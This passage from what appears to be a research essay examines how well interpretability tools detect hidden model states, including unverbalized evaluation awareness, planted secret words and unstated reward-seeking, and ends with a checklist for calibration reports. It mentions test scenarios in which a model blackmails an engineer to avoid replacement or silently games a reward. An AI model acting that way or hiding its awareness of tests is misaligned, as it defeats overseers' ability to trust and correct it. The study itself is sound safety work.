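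An auditor will rarely know the prior probability of every text, but may have a rough idea of how common a property is. Suppose a share *π* of the training corpus has the property and a share *π*₂ of the audited inputs does. If the decoder gives the property a probability of *q*, the corrected probability is

*q*₂ = *q* *π*₂/*π* / [*q* *π*₂/*π* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*₂)/(1 − *π*)].

This shortcut assumes that only the share of texts with the property has changed, while the mix of texts within each group, with and without the property, has stayed the same. For the same users and the property "asks to hide something", it gives 60% instead of the correct 80%, because A has become rarer among the harmless prompts.

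Large corrections also magnify small errors. If a property occurs in 1 in 1,000 training texts and the auditor expects it in 1 in 10, a decoder probability of 0.5% becomes 36%, and 2% becomes 69%. Telling 0.5% from 2% takes hundreds of samples. If the decoder never generates the property, reweighting its samples cannot recover it.

### From flagged tokens to flagged transcripts

Calibration tests usually concern one activation, but auditors draw conclusions about whole transcripts. The best-documented example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, and may not mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, get an NLA description for each, and have a language model grade them. They count the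 transcript as evaluation-aware if the grader flags any description.

With this rule, small error rates add up quickly. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the rule flags about 5% of transcripts by mistake. At 1% per token, it flags 39% by mistake. Errors within a transcript tend to occur together, which lowers these figures by an unknown amount.

The researchers checked the grader by hand on 186 descriptions and agreed with it on 97% of them. A false-alarm rate of 3% per description would still flag 78% of transcripts if errors were independent. The real rate must be far lower on ordinary transcripts, because the measure flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so their topic probably caused the flags.

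The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Anthropic reports awareness rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. If each figure also came from 50 transcripts, only the difference between 26% and the control would be clearly significant (*p* ≈ 0.004, compared with *p* ≈ 0.09 for 16%). The rate on ordinary conversations was under 1%, but these are a less suitable control for coding tests.

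The rule can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the NLA measure gave a lower rate of awareness than the model's written statements did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and if a statement of suspicion takes up 1% of a response, a sample of 50 random tokens will miss it 61% of the time. NLA descriptions of tokens right next to such statements didn't mention awareness either, so random sampling was not the only problem.

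An auditor can instead average the activations over a window and have the tool describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helped with fabricated records, since the signs of fabrication appeared throughout the invented passage. Averaging made secret words harder to find, because the NLA's descriptions included them mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. The best rule for combining tokens therefore depends on what the auditor is looking for, and the tester has to measure false alarms and misses for the rule as a whole.

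Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should affect this belief and checked whether their measure of it moved in the expected direction.

They began by comparing 16 evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. In another experiment, they added a vector to the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being tested. The measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

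These results fit the researchers' interpretation, but other explanations are possible. The NLA may have described the added vector itself, whether or not the vector changed what the model believed. Realistic prompts also contain fewer exam-like phrases, which an NLA can detect from the activation as facts about the text. Giving the same transcripts to a judge that sees only the text would help separate these explanations.

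The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, and they do not claim that it is calibrated. They warn against reading a score of 20% as the share of cases in which the model thinks someone is testing it, and they call the 50-token rule "arbitrary".

### From inputs to beliefs

An auditor who already has the transcript wants to know what it leaves out, such as the model's suspicions, its intentions or facts it won't state. Calibration on held-out inputs doesn't directly test a tool's claims about these.

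| Claim | What makes it true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a summary | The words of the prompt | Compare the claim with the transcript |
| The model is hiding the word "moon" | The model's training | Use models with known secrets |
| The model chose an even number to earn a reward | The effect of the reward on its choice | Change the reward and run the model again |

There is a reasonable case for expecting the decoder's reliability to carry over to claims about hidden states, because it uses the same weights for every claim and a network may represent an unstated suspicion much as it represents a stated one. Some claims about hidden states have also passed tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the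 reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The effect depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through the public interface.

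Bazzani and Mossing tested for knowledge that a model has but cannot report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The NLA therefore brings out information that the model would not have stated. All of that information came from the text, however, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate when it read only the text.

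The main argument against assuming that a decoder's reliability on inputs extends to a model's beliefs is that the decoder can be trained on the correct inputs, but nobody has labels for beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their study of false claims covers only claims about the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* likewise excludes the question of whether a description captures what the model goes on to compute. Šekrst and Geld compare the problem with human psychology, where people's accounts of their own reasons can differ from the processes that produced their behaviour.

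The most direct evidence against the usefulness of these tools comes from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tested whether tools help predict how a change to a prompt will affect a model's behaviour. Across two models, none of three activation-based tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool. NLA outputs explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the change did affect the behaviour. Usually a concept just appeared near the behaviour, and the reader had to guess whether one caused the other.

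Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, an auditor could not use even a perfectly calibrated decoder to learn why the model acted as it did.

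Planted secrets partly solve this problem, because researchers who train a model to hide something know what a correct reading would be. Torrielli and colleagues point out that in the secret-word task, the surrounding text never contains the word, so an oracle that only reconstructs the text will get the answer wrong. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered most of the words planted in their models from the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations.

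Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5% to 94%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated cut the rate to 1% or less on every data set they tried. The sign therefore labels each prompt without relying on any interpretability tool.

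Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations with three kinds of tool, none of which had learned what the sign meant. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, they report median AUROCs over four data sets of 0.63 for the best activation oracle setting, 0.66 for the best linear probe, and 0.72 for the best setting of the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely words. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same data sets. They did not test NLAs.

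Even this label is imperfect. The model produced the sign mainly when a prompt looked like an exam question, and hardly ever when the base model would have suspected the user's intentions. Auditors are usually more worried about suspicion of the user. In one data set, the first word of the prompt also predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, so a tool could do very well there without detecting any belief.

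Planted secrets may also be easier to read than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* notes that the tools that failed to predict ordinary behaviour do help in auditing games with narrowly fine-tuned models. Tests also usually include few models with planted secrets. Even if an oracle had read all eight models in *Telling FIBS* well, an auditor could be 95% confident only that its failure rate on similar models was below about 31%. Collecting thousands of transcripts from the same eight models would not lower that bound.

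Calibration on inputs is probably best treated as a minimum requirement. If a decoder is overconfident about input text, which anyone can check, it deserves little trust about a model's beliefs, which nobody can check directly. Passing the test gives an auditor some evidence, but not enough for a verdict. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that interpretability as a whole has problems as deep as those of behavioural tests, and that people overlook them while holding behavioural tests to a strict standard. They often claim that only interpretability can provide high reliability, because a deceptive model can fake its behaviour but not its internal processes.

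### What a calibration report should contain

1. **The exact setup.** Name the versions of the decoder and target network, the layer, the token positions, the temperature and the wording of any question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw oracle scores shift by up to 10% with simple rewording. Bauer and colleagues raised an oracle's score on one task from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 by giving it the last 50 activations instead of one.
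2. **The training checkpoint.** Repeat the tests after further training, even if reconstruction has improved. In Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs, scores for naming a plausible method for a maths problem and for dating a book declined late in training while reconstruction kept getting better.
3. **The target distribution.** State the input prior and the noise kernel, and whether the decoder saw noise in training.
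4. **Independent sample sizes.** Count documents, secrets and planted models separately from activations, and base the intervals on the smallest relevant unit.
5. **Every planned test.** List the test quantities chosen in advance and give the rank plots, coverage and held-out loss for all of them, including the failures. Say which data the tester used for repairs.
6. **Baselines.** Show how well someone could do with the prior alone, with the transcript alone, and with the same decoder but no activation.
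7. **Results by stratum.** For each dangerous kind of input, give the number of cases, the number of misses and the upper limit on the miss rate.
8. **Error rates for the final decision.** If the auditor flags transcripts, report false alarms and misses per transcript, using controls of similar length and subject. Include the grader's own error rates.
9. **Base rates.** Give the share of problems in the test set and the resulting probability of a real problem under several plausible priors.
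10. **Fit to the case under study.** Report how unusual the audited activations are compared with those in the test, and how well the samples re-encode.
11. **The type of claim.** Say whether the tests covered claims about inputs, planted secrets or causes of behaviour, and mark any conclusion in the audit that goes beyond them.
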